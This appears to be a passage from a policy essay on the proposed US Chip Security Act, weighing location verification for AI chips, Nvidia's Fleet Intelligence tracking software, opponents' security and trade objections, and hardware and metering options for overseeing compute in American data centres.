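Some people who worry about AI also worry about what governments would do with the power to verify it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that badly designed mechanisms could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. Operating licences are the clearest danger, because whoever issued them could decide who was allowed to run a large model. Leicht's *Locked Down* is about government control of AI in general rather than chip tracking. He fears "self-entrenching power concentration" and frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He expects governments to take more control whatever anyone says, so he wants security measures that distribute some of the power.

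Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax much as Plan A would regulate chips. Factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections, and Xanax remains cheap. The blog's rough guess is that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent.

The comparison is persuasive for registration and inspections, which would apply to chip factories and large companies, not ordinary people. It is less persuasive for letting governments halt chips, since no drug regulator can shut a pharmacy remotely. The Act would do much less than either proposal. American officials would mostly learn the approximate region of chips abroad, which gives them little power over anyone's use of AI. The danger would come from later additions, and Congress could judge each of those separately. Fist and colleagues offer a sensible test, which is whether an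 addition would create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

A weak check could also do harm if officials trusted it too much. If smugglers extracted the secret keys of several thousand chips in China, they could use the keys to fake the chips' locations. BIS would see a customer in Malaysia whose chips always responded on time, and under the hawks' plan it might approve a larger order, in which case the check would have increased smuggling.

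James Petrie, a specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia keeps the key inside the chip, where it is hard to remove. The article concedes that a motivated group with the right tools might remove it, but argues that an imperfect check still adds a layer of defence and raises the risk of getting caught. Avellar and Grunewald also want several layers, and cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which responded to its failure in Iraq by considering a broad range of information about a country's nuclear capabilities as well as inspecting declared sites.

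These replies work if officials use the check to decide where to look more closely. They are much weaker if passing the check earns a company more chips or persuades a government to give something up in a treaty. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that regulators might need extremely high confidence in verification before relaxing export controls. Verifying a treaty would be harder still, because the cheat could be a government with far more money and skill than a smuggling ring. Scher and Thiergart would rely more on physical access where the technology was not good enough, but China would have to agree to measures such as inspectors inside data centres.

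The campaign for the Act may also make such an agreement less likely. If American politicians present location verification as a way to beat China, Beijing may regard it as a weapon and refuse it in a treaty. Americans who supported it for that reason may be reluctant to let China verify chips in Virginia.

Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that export controls and enforcement against smuggling would strengthen the American position if the United States ever wanted a treaty, because China would have more to gain from a deal that gave it chips if it couldn't smuggle enough of them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a possible basis for such a deal, which is that regulators would have less need to keep chips out of rival countries if they could be sure what the chips were being used for.

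For this to work, the United States would have to be able to offer China more chips. Another part of the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, could make it harder for future administrations to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales to China, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The argument from the American lead is also in tension with the argument for a treaty. Scher and Thiergart accept that a secure lead might make international cooperation unnecessary for a while, and a president who believed the lead was secure would have little reason to bargain. Advocates who want both the lead and a treaty need the United States to be far enough ahead that China wants a deal, but not so far ahead that Washington sees no need for one.

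## The opponents' case: chipmakers, security specialists and the Chinese government

Critics oppose location verification for different reasons. American chipmakers want to keep selling abroad, security specialists want fewer ways for hackers to reach a chip, and the Chinese government suspects the United States of planting controls in equipment that Chinese companies buy. Between them, they argue that the technology is unproven, that it would give attackers a new way in, that foreign customers would buy chips elsewhere, and that the power to track chips would expand.

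Nvidia changed its position during the debate. In August 2025 it publicly attacked the idea of building remote controls into chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers to run its tracking software. This change makes it harder to argue that tracking cannot work or that customers will never accept it, but it does much less to address worries about hackers and government power.

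### Doubts about whether it works

In March 2026 John Neuffer, who heads the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main trade association for American chipmakers, said its members opposed chip diversion but could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) also warns that rushing complex and costly features into law could damage trust in American chips.

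It is fair to call the technology "untested", since the H100 prototype is far from a system that could track chips worldwide when their owners may cheat. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that even an accurate location may be of little use by itself, because a chip in a Singapore server could belong to Google's or Microsoft's regional cloud, or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model. Cotton and Huizenga, the Act's sponsors, accept part of this criticism. "No tool is foolproof," they wrote in their March letter to Lutnick, which Senator Cotton's office published.

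The objection that location verification is infeasible is much harder to defend. Bill Foster, the Democratic cosponsor, is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. While he was still planning a bill, he told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia had already built much of it into its products. Independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with him.

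Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed. MIT Technology Review, which interviewed him on 12 November 2026, considered this a bigger admission than anything Nvidia had said in public, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Foster had not asked the representatives why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. He has the background to understand a technical answer, but he also wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

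When the magazine asked Nvidia about the subject in early October, the company avoided the question, Infobae reports. It replied that the authorities and the press had found only an insignificant amount of diversion compared with the computing capacity China already had. This is an argument that tracking is unnecessary, not that it is impossible. It also covers only detected smuggling, and Epoch AI's central guess is that three quarters of all smuggling goes undetected.

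Neuffer's statement fits the May 2025 bills better than the later House texts, which list audits among the accepted mechanisms, because audits are neither new nor infeasible. His objection still applies to delay-based verification, and is a good reason to test that method in a few countries before relying on it everywhere.

### A new way in for attackers

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy has long opposed backdoors in encryption, meaning built-in ways around a system's normal protections, and it makes a similar argument about chips. A company that adds a location check for export will probably sell the same chip in the United States and allied countries. Anyone who found a flaw in the check might then be able to locate chips in military, government and infrastructure systems. The center is more worried that attackers could use the check as an entry point to disrupt or disable the chips,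 which could cost lives if a hospital depended on them and had no fallback. Older chips would keep any flaws for years, and security teams already struggle to protect products near the end of their lives.

Location data is at risk because a hostile government would like a list of another country's AI data centres and the number of chips in each. Most of the risk comes from the registry, since the landmark servers would record only roughly how far away each chip is.

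A delay-based check, unlike a kill switch, includes no command to slow down or stop the chip. A programming mistake could still let an attacker in, as it could in any software that handles messages from the internet, but the attacker would have to find the mistake and then work out how to take control of the chip.

The Center concludes that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch. It bases this on the original Senate bill's study of modifying smuggled chips, but the study would not itself require a kill switch.

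Security specialists say a company can build location verification without weakening the chip or exposing customers' information, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The article does not name the specialists or explain how a company would do this. Their claim is plausible for a small program that only signs and returns numbers, but it would need outside testing before anyone installed the program on hundreds of thousands of expensive machines.

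### The Clipper Chip and Nvidia's 2025 statement

Nvidia made its own security argument in early August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips it sells for AI) "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Reber had worked on cybersecurity for the US government, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

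Reber argued that good security depends on several layers of protection, so that one failure cannot bring down a whole system. In his view, a switch that could turn off every chip would be a single point of failure. He compared it to buying a car when the dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He also cited Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that researchers found in ordinary processors. Governments and companies had worked together to remove those flaws, and he thought it made no sense for a law to create new ones.

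Reber and the Center cite the Clipper Chip as a precedent. The US National Security Agency introduced it in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while letting the government listen in. Government agencies would hold the keys, and each communication carried a block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, that investigators could use to find the right key. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T revealed a serious design flaw. The Center says that only one commercial phone used the chip, and that support for it in Congress and the Clinton administration collapsed.

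Matt Blaze, the researcher who found the Clipper Chip's flaw, showed that users could send a fake access field and keep the encryption, which would stop investigators from reading their messages. The flaw did not let strangers eavesdrop, so the Center's claim that it allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor is misleading. The Clipper Chip is therefore a better precedent for smugglers faking a chip's location than for hackers taking control of it.

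The Clipper Chip also suggests that location checks could hurt sales, because few people wanted a phone that let the government listen in. But a location check reveals much less than the Clipper Chip, which would have exposed what people said.

Reber objected to controls built into hardware that could disable a chip without its owner's knowledge or consent. His statement doesn't discuss location verification. He had no objection to optional software under the user's control, such as a phone's "find my phone" feature, so Nvidia could release optional tracking software four months later without contradicting him.

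### Beijing's questions about the H20

Reber was responding to China as well as to American politicians. At the end of July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had summoned Nvidia over the H20, which Nvidia made for Chinese data centres within the limits of US export controls. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor. According to heise's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*, the alleged technology included "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown". Nvidia denied that its chips had a backdoor or a kill switch.

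The accusation is weak evidence that the H20 had any such feature. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic processors, so it had a reason to raise doubts about American ones. But American politicians had made the suspicion easy to believe. Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act less than three months earlier, and the White House's AI Action Plan had just recommended exploring location verification. The regulator's meeting with Nvidia covered these American efforts as well as the H20's other alleged risks, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

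The regulator questioned the company in response to proposals in Congress and the White House, before the United States had required anything. Other governments could react in the same way.

### Customers who might buy elsewhere

Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, expects Chinese companies to advertise their products as "tracking-free" if the Act passes. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, he says friendly countries are already becoming more suspicious of American technology. Some want to replace American software with open-source alternatives, and others have banned their governments from using certain American products. Flynn considers these suspicions unfounded but thinks a government tracking requirement would make them worse. He would rather give BIS more money and staff.

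The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also makes a commercial argument. It expects location checks to require extra components and use more power, which would make the chips slightly slower. That might be true of new hardware, but it is much less of a problem for software that sends a few short messages a day.

Six companies disagree. They wrote to congressional leaders that the Act would "lead to increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They think buyers and chipmakers will do more business if they can be confident that a sale is legal. Neither side of the industry has sales figures to support its prediction.

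International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, says it would promise to install tracking software if that helped its customers get approval for chips. Richard Rudometkin of the company told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, "by all means, we're going to do it". He was less happy about BIS's new licence rules for Southeast Asia, because honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another round of compliance, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region".

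Rudometkin is one seller, but his reaction suggests that delays may deter customers more than tracking does. Some of Flynn's own evidence suggests the same. He notes that Chinese telecommunications companies successfully sell "highly sensitive systems" to America's partner countries. If those countries accept Chinese equipment despite the risk of spying, they may also accept a location check on a faster American chip.

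Flynn has a stronger case about governments than about cloud companies. A defence ministry might refuse any equipment that reports to another country, however fast it is, while a cloud company in Johor mainly needs chips that its customers will rent. He also distinguishes between companies that adopt location verification for "valid commercial reasons" and a government that requires it. Nvidia has since blurred that distinction with its own requirement, which is partly meant to help American officials carry out audits.

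### From optional software to a requirement

In December 2025 reporters learned that Nvidia had been privately demonstrating software that could indicate which country a chip was in. It would be an optional update that customers could install, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. An Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from how long it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers, TRT World reports. Nvidia planned to start with Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support two older generations.

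Nvidia announced the product that month as a data-centre management tool that would let operators find overheating chips, reduce wasted power and spot faulty parts early. The company called the service "opt-in" and "customer-installed", and repeated that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The announcement did not mention smuggling. By May 2026 the product, now called Fleet Intelligence, was generally available and free.

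Nvidia then began to use access to its chips as leverage. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Other companies could still decline, and Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would have to join.

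The 30 November requirement went further because it applied to "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced it the day before Jensen Huang's closed-door questioning in the House. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* says the requirement applies to "some" overseas providers, but Martin describes it as applying to non-US neoclouds in general.

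Either way, the requirement leaves out companies that buy chips for their own use. Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case, allegedly ordered its servers on the basis that they were for its own use, so it might not have had to install anything. Nvidia says it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery. But the company has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a provider that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

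On the day of the announcement, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped the Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia late the previous year. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* also reports doubts about Nvidia's new chief compliance officer, who will answer to both Huang and the board. John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, expected the role to be "more ceremonial than substantive". The doubts matter because Nvidia is now collecting evidence about its own customers, and its employees may have to decide what to do when a large buyer's chips go missing.

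### What Fleet Intelligence reports, and to whom

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. It reads the chips' power use, temperature, workload level, memory and network performance, errors and software settings, and sends the results to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. The customer sees them on a dashboard. The agent can only read this information, not change how the machine runs. Nvidia is publishing the agent's code so that outsiders can check what it collects.

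Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can also confirm by attestation that a chip is genuine. A separate Nvidia service compares the chip's signed measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail, either daily or when the customer asks. This works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but it cannot check their identity this way. This gap is important because the Super Micro indictment involved both models.

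Nvidia has published much less about how the product determines location. Its technical introduction says that customers can view their chips by "compute zones", groups of machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. It describes no landmark servers and gives no margin of error. The description of the timing method comes from the official's account in December 2025. If the customer merely tells the software where its machines are, the result is still a company certification. If Nvidia's servers measure the delay, the result is close to the check that the Act's supporters want.

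Accounts also conflict about what data Nvidia can see. TechCrunch reported that the software "does not provide data directly to Nvidia", according to Korea JoongAng Daily, and Tom's Hardware says Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. But Nvidia says the readings go to a service it runs, and that it will collect anonymous fault data from all users. These descriptions could all be true if Nvidia stores each customer's data but restricts what its staff may view. Foreign customers could judge those restrictions only if Nvidia published them.

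BIS does not appear to receive a continuous feed. Nvidia says the software will let export officials audit the chips, which suggests that they would request records when they wanted to check a particular provider. The software also cannot find a chip that was smuggled before anyone installed the software on it. It covers more than 100,000 chips, while Epoch AI's range for the number smuggled starts at 211,000.

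Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence to all owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre chips, including American ones. Lambda, an American cloud company, tested an early version, and its chief scientist praised the software for catching failures across Lambda's Blackwell and Hopper chips. The November requirement applies only to foreign providers, so it does not oblige American customers to run the software.

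### How far a tracking power might spread

Some opponents expect location checks to lead to stronger controls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points to two proposals from January 2024. RAND, a research institute, suggested chips that would perform only a certain amount of processing before the user had to renew a licence, and chips that could communicate only with certain other chips. CNAS proposed similar mechanisms, and also that users report data about their processing to manufacturers. Flynn fears workload verification, which he says an earlier version of the Act raised as a possibility. He thinks even hinting at it would alarm foreign customers.

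Foster is one of the Act's leading backers, and his plans support this fear. Before the House bill appeared, he told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and rules to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The startup restriction, which is the idea behind his planned 2027 bill, would require Congress to pass another law.

So far, the Act has mostly become narrower. The May 2025 version covered expensive gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, according to heise, whereas the June 2026 amendment covers only data-centre products. By contrast, Nvidia's software went from an optional maintenance tool to a condition of doing business for some foreign companies in less than a year, although no law required the change.

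Flynn is concerned with foreign customers, the Center mainly with hackers, and Reber with controls that an owner has not agreed to. None of them predicts that the government would use location checks on American data centres. Reber's comparison with the parking brake comes closest to a civil-liberties argument, because an American owner would have as much reason to object to such a control as a Malaysian one.

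A libertarian could take that argument further. If chipmakers sell the same chips at home and abroad, American data centres will have the hardware for a location check whether or not their owners want one. Congress could then require them to use it without waiting for a new chip design. This is a reasonable concern about a future Congress, but a weaker reason to reject a check on exports, since Nvidia already sells both the chips and the software to American customers.

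## Whether the mechanism could measure compute inside the United States

If American data centres ran the same location check as foreign ones, the government could confirm roughly where many AI chips were, but it would learn almost nothing about what they computed, which is mainly what domestic compute oversight depends on. A regulator could reuse the chips' secret keys and a registry of their owners, but would need other tools to measure the computation.

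### Five things a regulator would need to know

If the government wanted to know whether any American company was training a model above a certain size, delay-based verification would mainly help with one of the five questions below. This method times a chip's reply to calculate the farthest away the chip could be.

| Question | What a location check contributes | What would answer it better |
|---|---|---|
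| Who holds the chips, and how many? | Confirms that a particular chip exists and is running, but does not identify its owner | A registry of sales and owners, with occasional counts |
| Where are they? | The approximate region | The owner's declared address and a visit |
| Which chips work together as one cluster? | Nothing, since neighbouring chips may belong to different clusters | Network management software, or a look at the cabling |
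| What are they running? | Nothing | Workload verification |
| For how long, and how intensively? | Shows only that a chip was on when it replied | Meters, billing records or electricity use |

The mechanism would establish even a chip's location only roughly. If a chip replies to a landmark in northern Virginia within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 km away, assuming the signal travels at fibre speed. That area includes Washington, Baltimore, Richmond and many data centres, so the reply would not show which building the chip was in or which company ran it.

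Researchers treat most of these questions as separate technical problems. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists chip location, computing workloads and limits on use separately. O'Gara and colleagues also separate location from cluster configuration, meaning which chips a company has connected closely enough to train one model. Even a perfect location check would therefore leave the other problems unsolved.

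### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

Avellar and Grunewald give a formula that a cloud provider could use to work out how much computing a customer had done:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, since it spends some of its time waiting for data. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 40% is a reasonable utilisation for a large training run. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so 10,000 H100s would perform:

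10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

President Biden's revoked executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. About 32,000 H100s would reach that in 90 days. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵, which 10,000 H100s would pass in about a month.

A complete record of chips and their locations would let a regulator rule some sites out. Even at full speed for the whole 90 days, a site with 10,000 H100s would perform only about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, so it could not complete a 10²⁶ run by itself. The limit is higher if the developer uses less precise arithmetic, which runs faster.

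The record would be much less informative about a site with 32,000 chips. The chips might all be training one model or answering chatbot users' questions, or the owner might have rented them to 320 customers, 100 chips each. The chips' replies to a landmark would look the same in all three cases.

One training run can also use several sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes methods that need so little communication between sites that start-ups have trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections. One project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. These models had at most 10 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns, and it is unclear whether the methods can work for the most advanced models. If they do, a regulator could no longer assess each site separately.

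A count of chips becomes more useful once the regulator also has records of how the chips were used. Over 90 days, 32,000 chips provide 69 million chip-hours, and a 10²⁶-operation run would need nearly all of them. If the company can prove that 60 million were used to serve users, the remaining 9 million could produce only about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations at the same utilisation. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of check compute accounting. It fails if the company has left chips out of the count, which a location system with a good registry could help prevent. The regulator would also have to add up the unexplained hours across sites, because eight sites like this one would together have enough for a 10²⁶-operation run.

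The number of operations is itself an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Ansari notes that developers can improve an existing model by fine-tuning it (training it further on selected data), typically using less than 1% of the computing that went into the original training. They can also use a large model to train a smaller one that stays below the threshold. Giving a finished model more computing time to answer each question can also make it more capable, and a limit on training compute would not cover that.

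### From location to control

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware by how ready they were in April 2026. On his scale, "near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. Where his sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious rating. The table applies his ratings to the steps between identifying a chip and controlling its use.

| Step | Added hardware or software | Readiness in 2026 | Do earlier steps help? |
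|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A secret key and certificate in each chip | Already in recent Nvidia chips, though not proof against an owner who attacks the hardware | This is the starting point |
| Location | Firmware, landmark servers and network access | Near-term in software; strong tamper resistance needs research | Yes: the chip must prove its identity |
| Counts by owner | A registry, with reports of sales, moves and retirements | Near-term | Yes: identity prevents double counting, and location helps to check entries |
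| Workload verification | Meters and classifiers, or a secure processor beside the chip | Classification works with cooperative operators; tamper-resistant metering needs research | Partly: identity shows which chip a measurement came from, and the count gives the total to explain |
| Operating licences | A licence checker, a meter and a way to slow or stop the chip | Needs research | Partly: identity ties a licence to one chip, but location matters only if the licence is limited to a place |

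Ansari's rating for location may already be out of date, because Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to run its tracking software. The later steps are less developed.

A regulator that had counted a company's chips would usually want to know how they were connected before trying to verify their work. According to O'Gara and colleagues, network management software already shows the operator a great deal about these connections. A cooperative company could share that information with the regulator, but a dishonest one might alter it first. It would be more secure to encrypt all traffic between chips and control who receives the keys. The H100 can already encrypt its connection to the rest of the server, but O'Gara and colleagues think the faster links between chips would probably need extra hardware.

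Workload verification covers tasks of very different difficulty, the simplest of which is measuring how much computing a chip has done. H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari thinks they offer weak protection against a dishonest owner. He would use the counters in the near term for domestic regulation, where operators cooperate, and reserve sealed hardware for international agreements. That seems sensible, because an American cloud company might be tempted to understate its computing but is much less likely than a foreign government to take chips apart.

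A regulator might also want to distinguish training from inference, which is the use of a finished model. Earlier classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but only for operators who were not trying to hide anything. Ansari wrote in April that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against disguised workloads. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari assembled 93 training workloads for *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) and disguised 59 of them as inference or as something other than AI. They also included 40 inference workloads and 19 unrelated to machine learning.

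This is the right kind of test, although 152 workloads are a small sample of what people run on AI chips. Rahman and Tajdari also aim to avoid slowing the chips, which matters for any system that runs all the time. They cite another method, WAVE, whose detailed measurements add between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time, so an hour's work would take at least 13 hours.

The hardest task is checking details such as which data a company used or whether it ran a required safety test. One approach uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it ran without revealing the data, but O'Gara and colleagues list using this technology across many chips and servers as an open problem. Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative in which an inspector re-runs a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. An American company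 and its regulator should find it easier to agree on such a data centre than the United States and China would.

Operating licences go further because they control a chip instead of reporting on it. O'Gara and colleagues explain how one could work:

1. The regulator signs a digital licence for a stated amount of computing on one particular chip.
2. The chip checks the signature, the device number and the licence's serial number, so that nobody can forge a licence, move it to another chip or use it twice.
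3. A meter counts the work that the chip does.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

In one RAND design that Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal speed. The idea has a commercial precedent, since Intel already sells a product that unlocks some chip functions for customers who pay for a licence. Nobody has shown that the design would survive an attack by an owner with physical access to the chip.

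This type of control would also take years to spread. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If work started in December 2026, enough chips would be in use sometime between 2032 and 2034. Foster's planned licensing bill could not by itself shorten that time.

Licensing a chip's operation requires identifying the chip, but not knowing where it is. Nvidia had built identification into its chips before Congress considered the Chip Security Act. Location verification would therefore do less to prepare for domestic control than the order of the steps suggests.

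### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal, which would combine workload verification and licensing in one device. Each AI chip and its memory would be sealed in an enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could record, sign or block it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

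To measure a training run, each guarantee processor would produce a signed receipt for the computation used to produce a result, such as one round of updates to a model. The receipt would travel with the result to the next chip, whose guarantee processor would add its own contribution. When training ended, the processors could add up the receipts and report that training had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The company would not have to reveal the exact total, the data or the model.

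This method also has to prevent a company from doing some of the work on other chips and then feeding in the results as though they were ordinary training data. Petrie and colleagues consider this problem open but likely solvable.

The system is "flexible" because its owner or a government could change what it checks. An owner could use it only to prove claims to a customer or regulator, in which case the regulator would depend on the owner to share information. A government could instead load binding limits on the chip's use, such as a maximum training run size, and the chip could stop working if it missed a regular update, which would let the regulator shut down the machine.

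Petrie and colleagues say that a location check needs only a chip that can reliably prove its identity, not the full system. A working location check would not provide the enclosure, the second processor or the receipts, though the enclosure would make the check more trustworthy by protecting the secret key.

One sketch of a path from export controls to wider oversight begins with companies adding better security to protect their models from theft. Governments would then require that security in some foreign data centres. Later, perhaps after a serious AI incident, they would extend the requirement to the leading developers as part of an international agreement. The sketch relied partly on the now-repealed AI Diffusion Rule. In it, companies' fear of theft matters at least as much as export control, so the technology could develop without the Chip Security Act.

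A domestic regulator could use a less secure version of the mechanism without waiting for one that could withstand a foreign government. Petrie and colleagues suggest that less secure versions could help domestic regulation better protect privacy, because companies could prove a few facts without handing over their records. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers designs ranging from software changes to custom hardware. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, while Petrie and colleagues expect very strong physical security to take several years.

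In 2026, Ansari still placed the whole approach in the research stage and noted that nobody had published an estimate of how much passing all of a chip's data through a second processor would slow the chip. Fitting the enclosures would also be a large job, because a site with 32,000 chips would need 4,000 enclosures even with eight chips in each. O'Gara and colleagues warn that sealing chips could make them harder to cool.

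Chips also cannot determine some things, such as a user's intent. A guarantee processor might establish that a model was looking for flaws in a computer system, but not whether the user wanted to repair or exploit them.

### What the Chip Security Act could leave for domestic use

The secret key would be the part of a location system most useful to a domestic regulator, since it could tie a measurement, a registry entry or a licence to one physical chip. Firmware that signs replies to a landmark might also be adapted to sign meter readings, although engineers would still have to build a meter that the owner could not alter. A registry of foreign owners would provide a format for an American registry but would supply few of its entries. The landmarks would be the least useful part because they measure only delay.

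American customers very probably have the same key hardware as foreign ones. Nvidia sells the same chip models in both markets, and it added the hardware to protect customers' data, not to enforce export controls. It is less certain that the firmware would be the same. Nvidia could release one version worldwide, with the location check switched off for American customers, or make a separate version for exports. The June 2026 amendment does not direct the Commerce Department to require either.

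A chip with the firmware would report its location only if the customer installed Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software and the data centre let the chip contact outside servers. Extending the location check to recent chips in Virginia would therefore mostly require a legal order and some changes to software and network settings. Verifying workloads would also require new technology.

If companies complied with the Act through audits and certifications, there might be no landmarks or new firmware, even for exported chips. The audit system could still help with domestic oversight. Avellar and Grunewald note that there is currently no official scheme for accrediting export auditors. If BIS created one, the same auditors could learn to count chips in the United States as well as abroad. An American cloud company that had to certify its foreign chips would also need a reliable inventory of them,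 and it might well keep one for its domestic sites too. For domestic oversight, trained auditors could be more useful than a network of landmarks, because someone inside a data centre can also examine the cabling and ask to see the usage records.

### Simpler ways to oversee American data centres

The easiest method is to require companies to report. According to Ansari, Biden's order covered both large training runs and cloud providers whose clusters had fast networking and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. On the figures used above, a cluster would need 100,000 H100s to reach that speed. A cluster of 32,000 would have fallen below that threshold, but a 90-day training run on it would have reached the threshold for training runs.

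Ansari considers the order evidence that this kind of reporting is administratively possible. But he notes that the United States, like the European Union and Britain, never set up an independent technical way to check the figures. A location check would not fill that gap, because a company could report its chips honestly and still understate what it had done with them.

Cloud providers' billing records would be a better check. Providers already record which chips each customer uses and for how long. Avellar and Grunewald propose that foreign providers use these records to calculate how much computing each customer does, compare the result with the total hours billed, and report twice a year. A provider that cannot measure utilisation could assume a standard value. The same method would work in the United States with no change to the chips.

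These records have two weaknesses. A customer can divide a large job among several providers, so the providers or the regulator would have to combine their figures. A developer that trains on its own machines has no outside provider to confirm what it reports.

Measuring electricity use could help with the second problem. Ansari wrote in April that no published study had measured how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) provided some figures six months later. In a typical large training run, the chips repeat the same cycle in step, so the whole building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The paper's method tracks that rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

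On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs at sites whose operators claimed to be doing only inference, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the training, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle succeeded. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of such runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases. In small experiments, models trained this way needed about two to four times as much computing to reach the same quality.

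These results are encouraging for something as simple as an electricity meter, but they come from simulated data centres. If a regulator checked 300 honest sites every day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would also produce a false alarm about every three days. An alarm would show that a site was probably training something, and the regulator would then need records or a visit to find out what.

Sensors can also measure individual chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses readings of the electric current that an H200 draws to check the operator's account of what the chip is running. The readings come from real hardware rather than a simulation, but a test on one specially equipped chip is far from showing that the method could check 32,000.

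Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start at once, though they would need permission to enter. Inspectors could count chips, see how the owner had connected them and compare a company's reports with its internal logs. Inspecting many sites would be expensive, but few companies in the United States can train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

A regulator could combine these methods without needing chips to report their location. It could ask every large operator for a report, check the report against billing records and electricity use, and send inspectors when the figures didn't match.

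Location verification checks where chips are, which is not in doubt for a known American data centre. A site with 32,000 H100s uses tens of megawatts of electricity, and its suppliers, its power company and usually the local authorities know where it is.

Location checks would become more useful inside the United States if regulators had to track many small sites, or if smugglers bought chips for an American address and then sent them abroad. A check could then reveal that a registered chip had stopped responding from the expected region.

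## What law would be needed to apply it to American data centres

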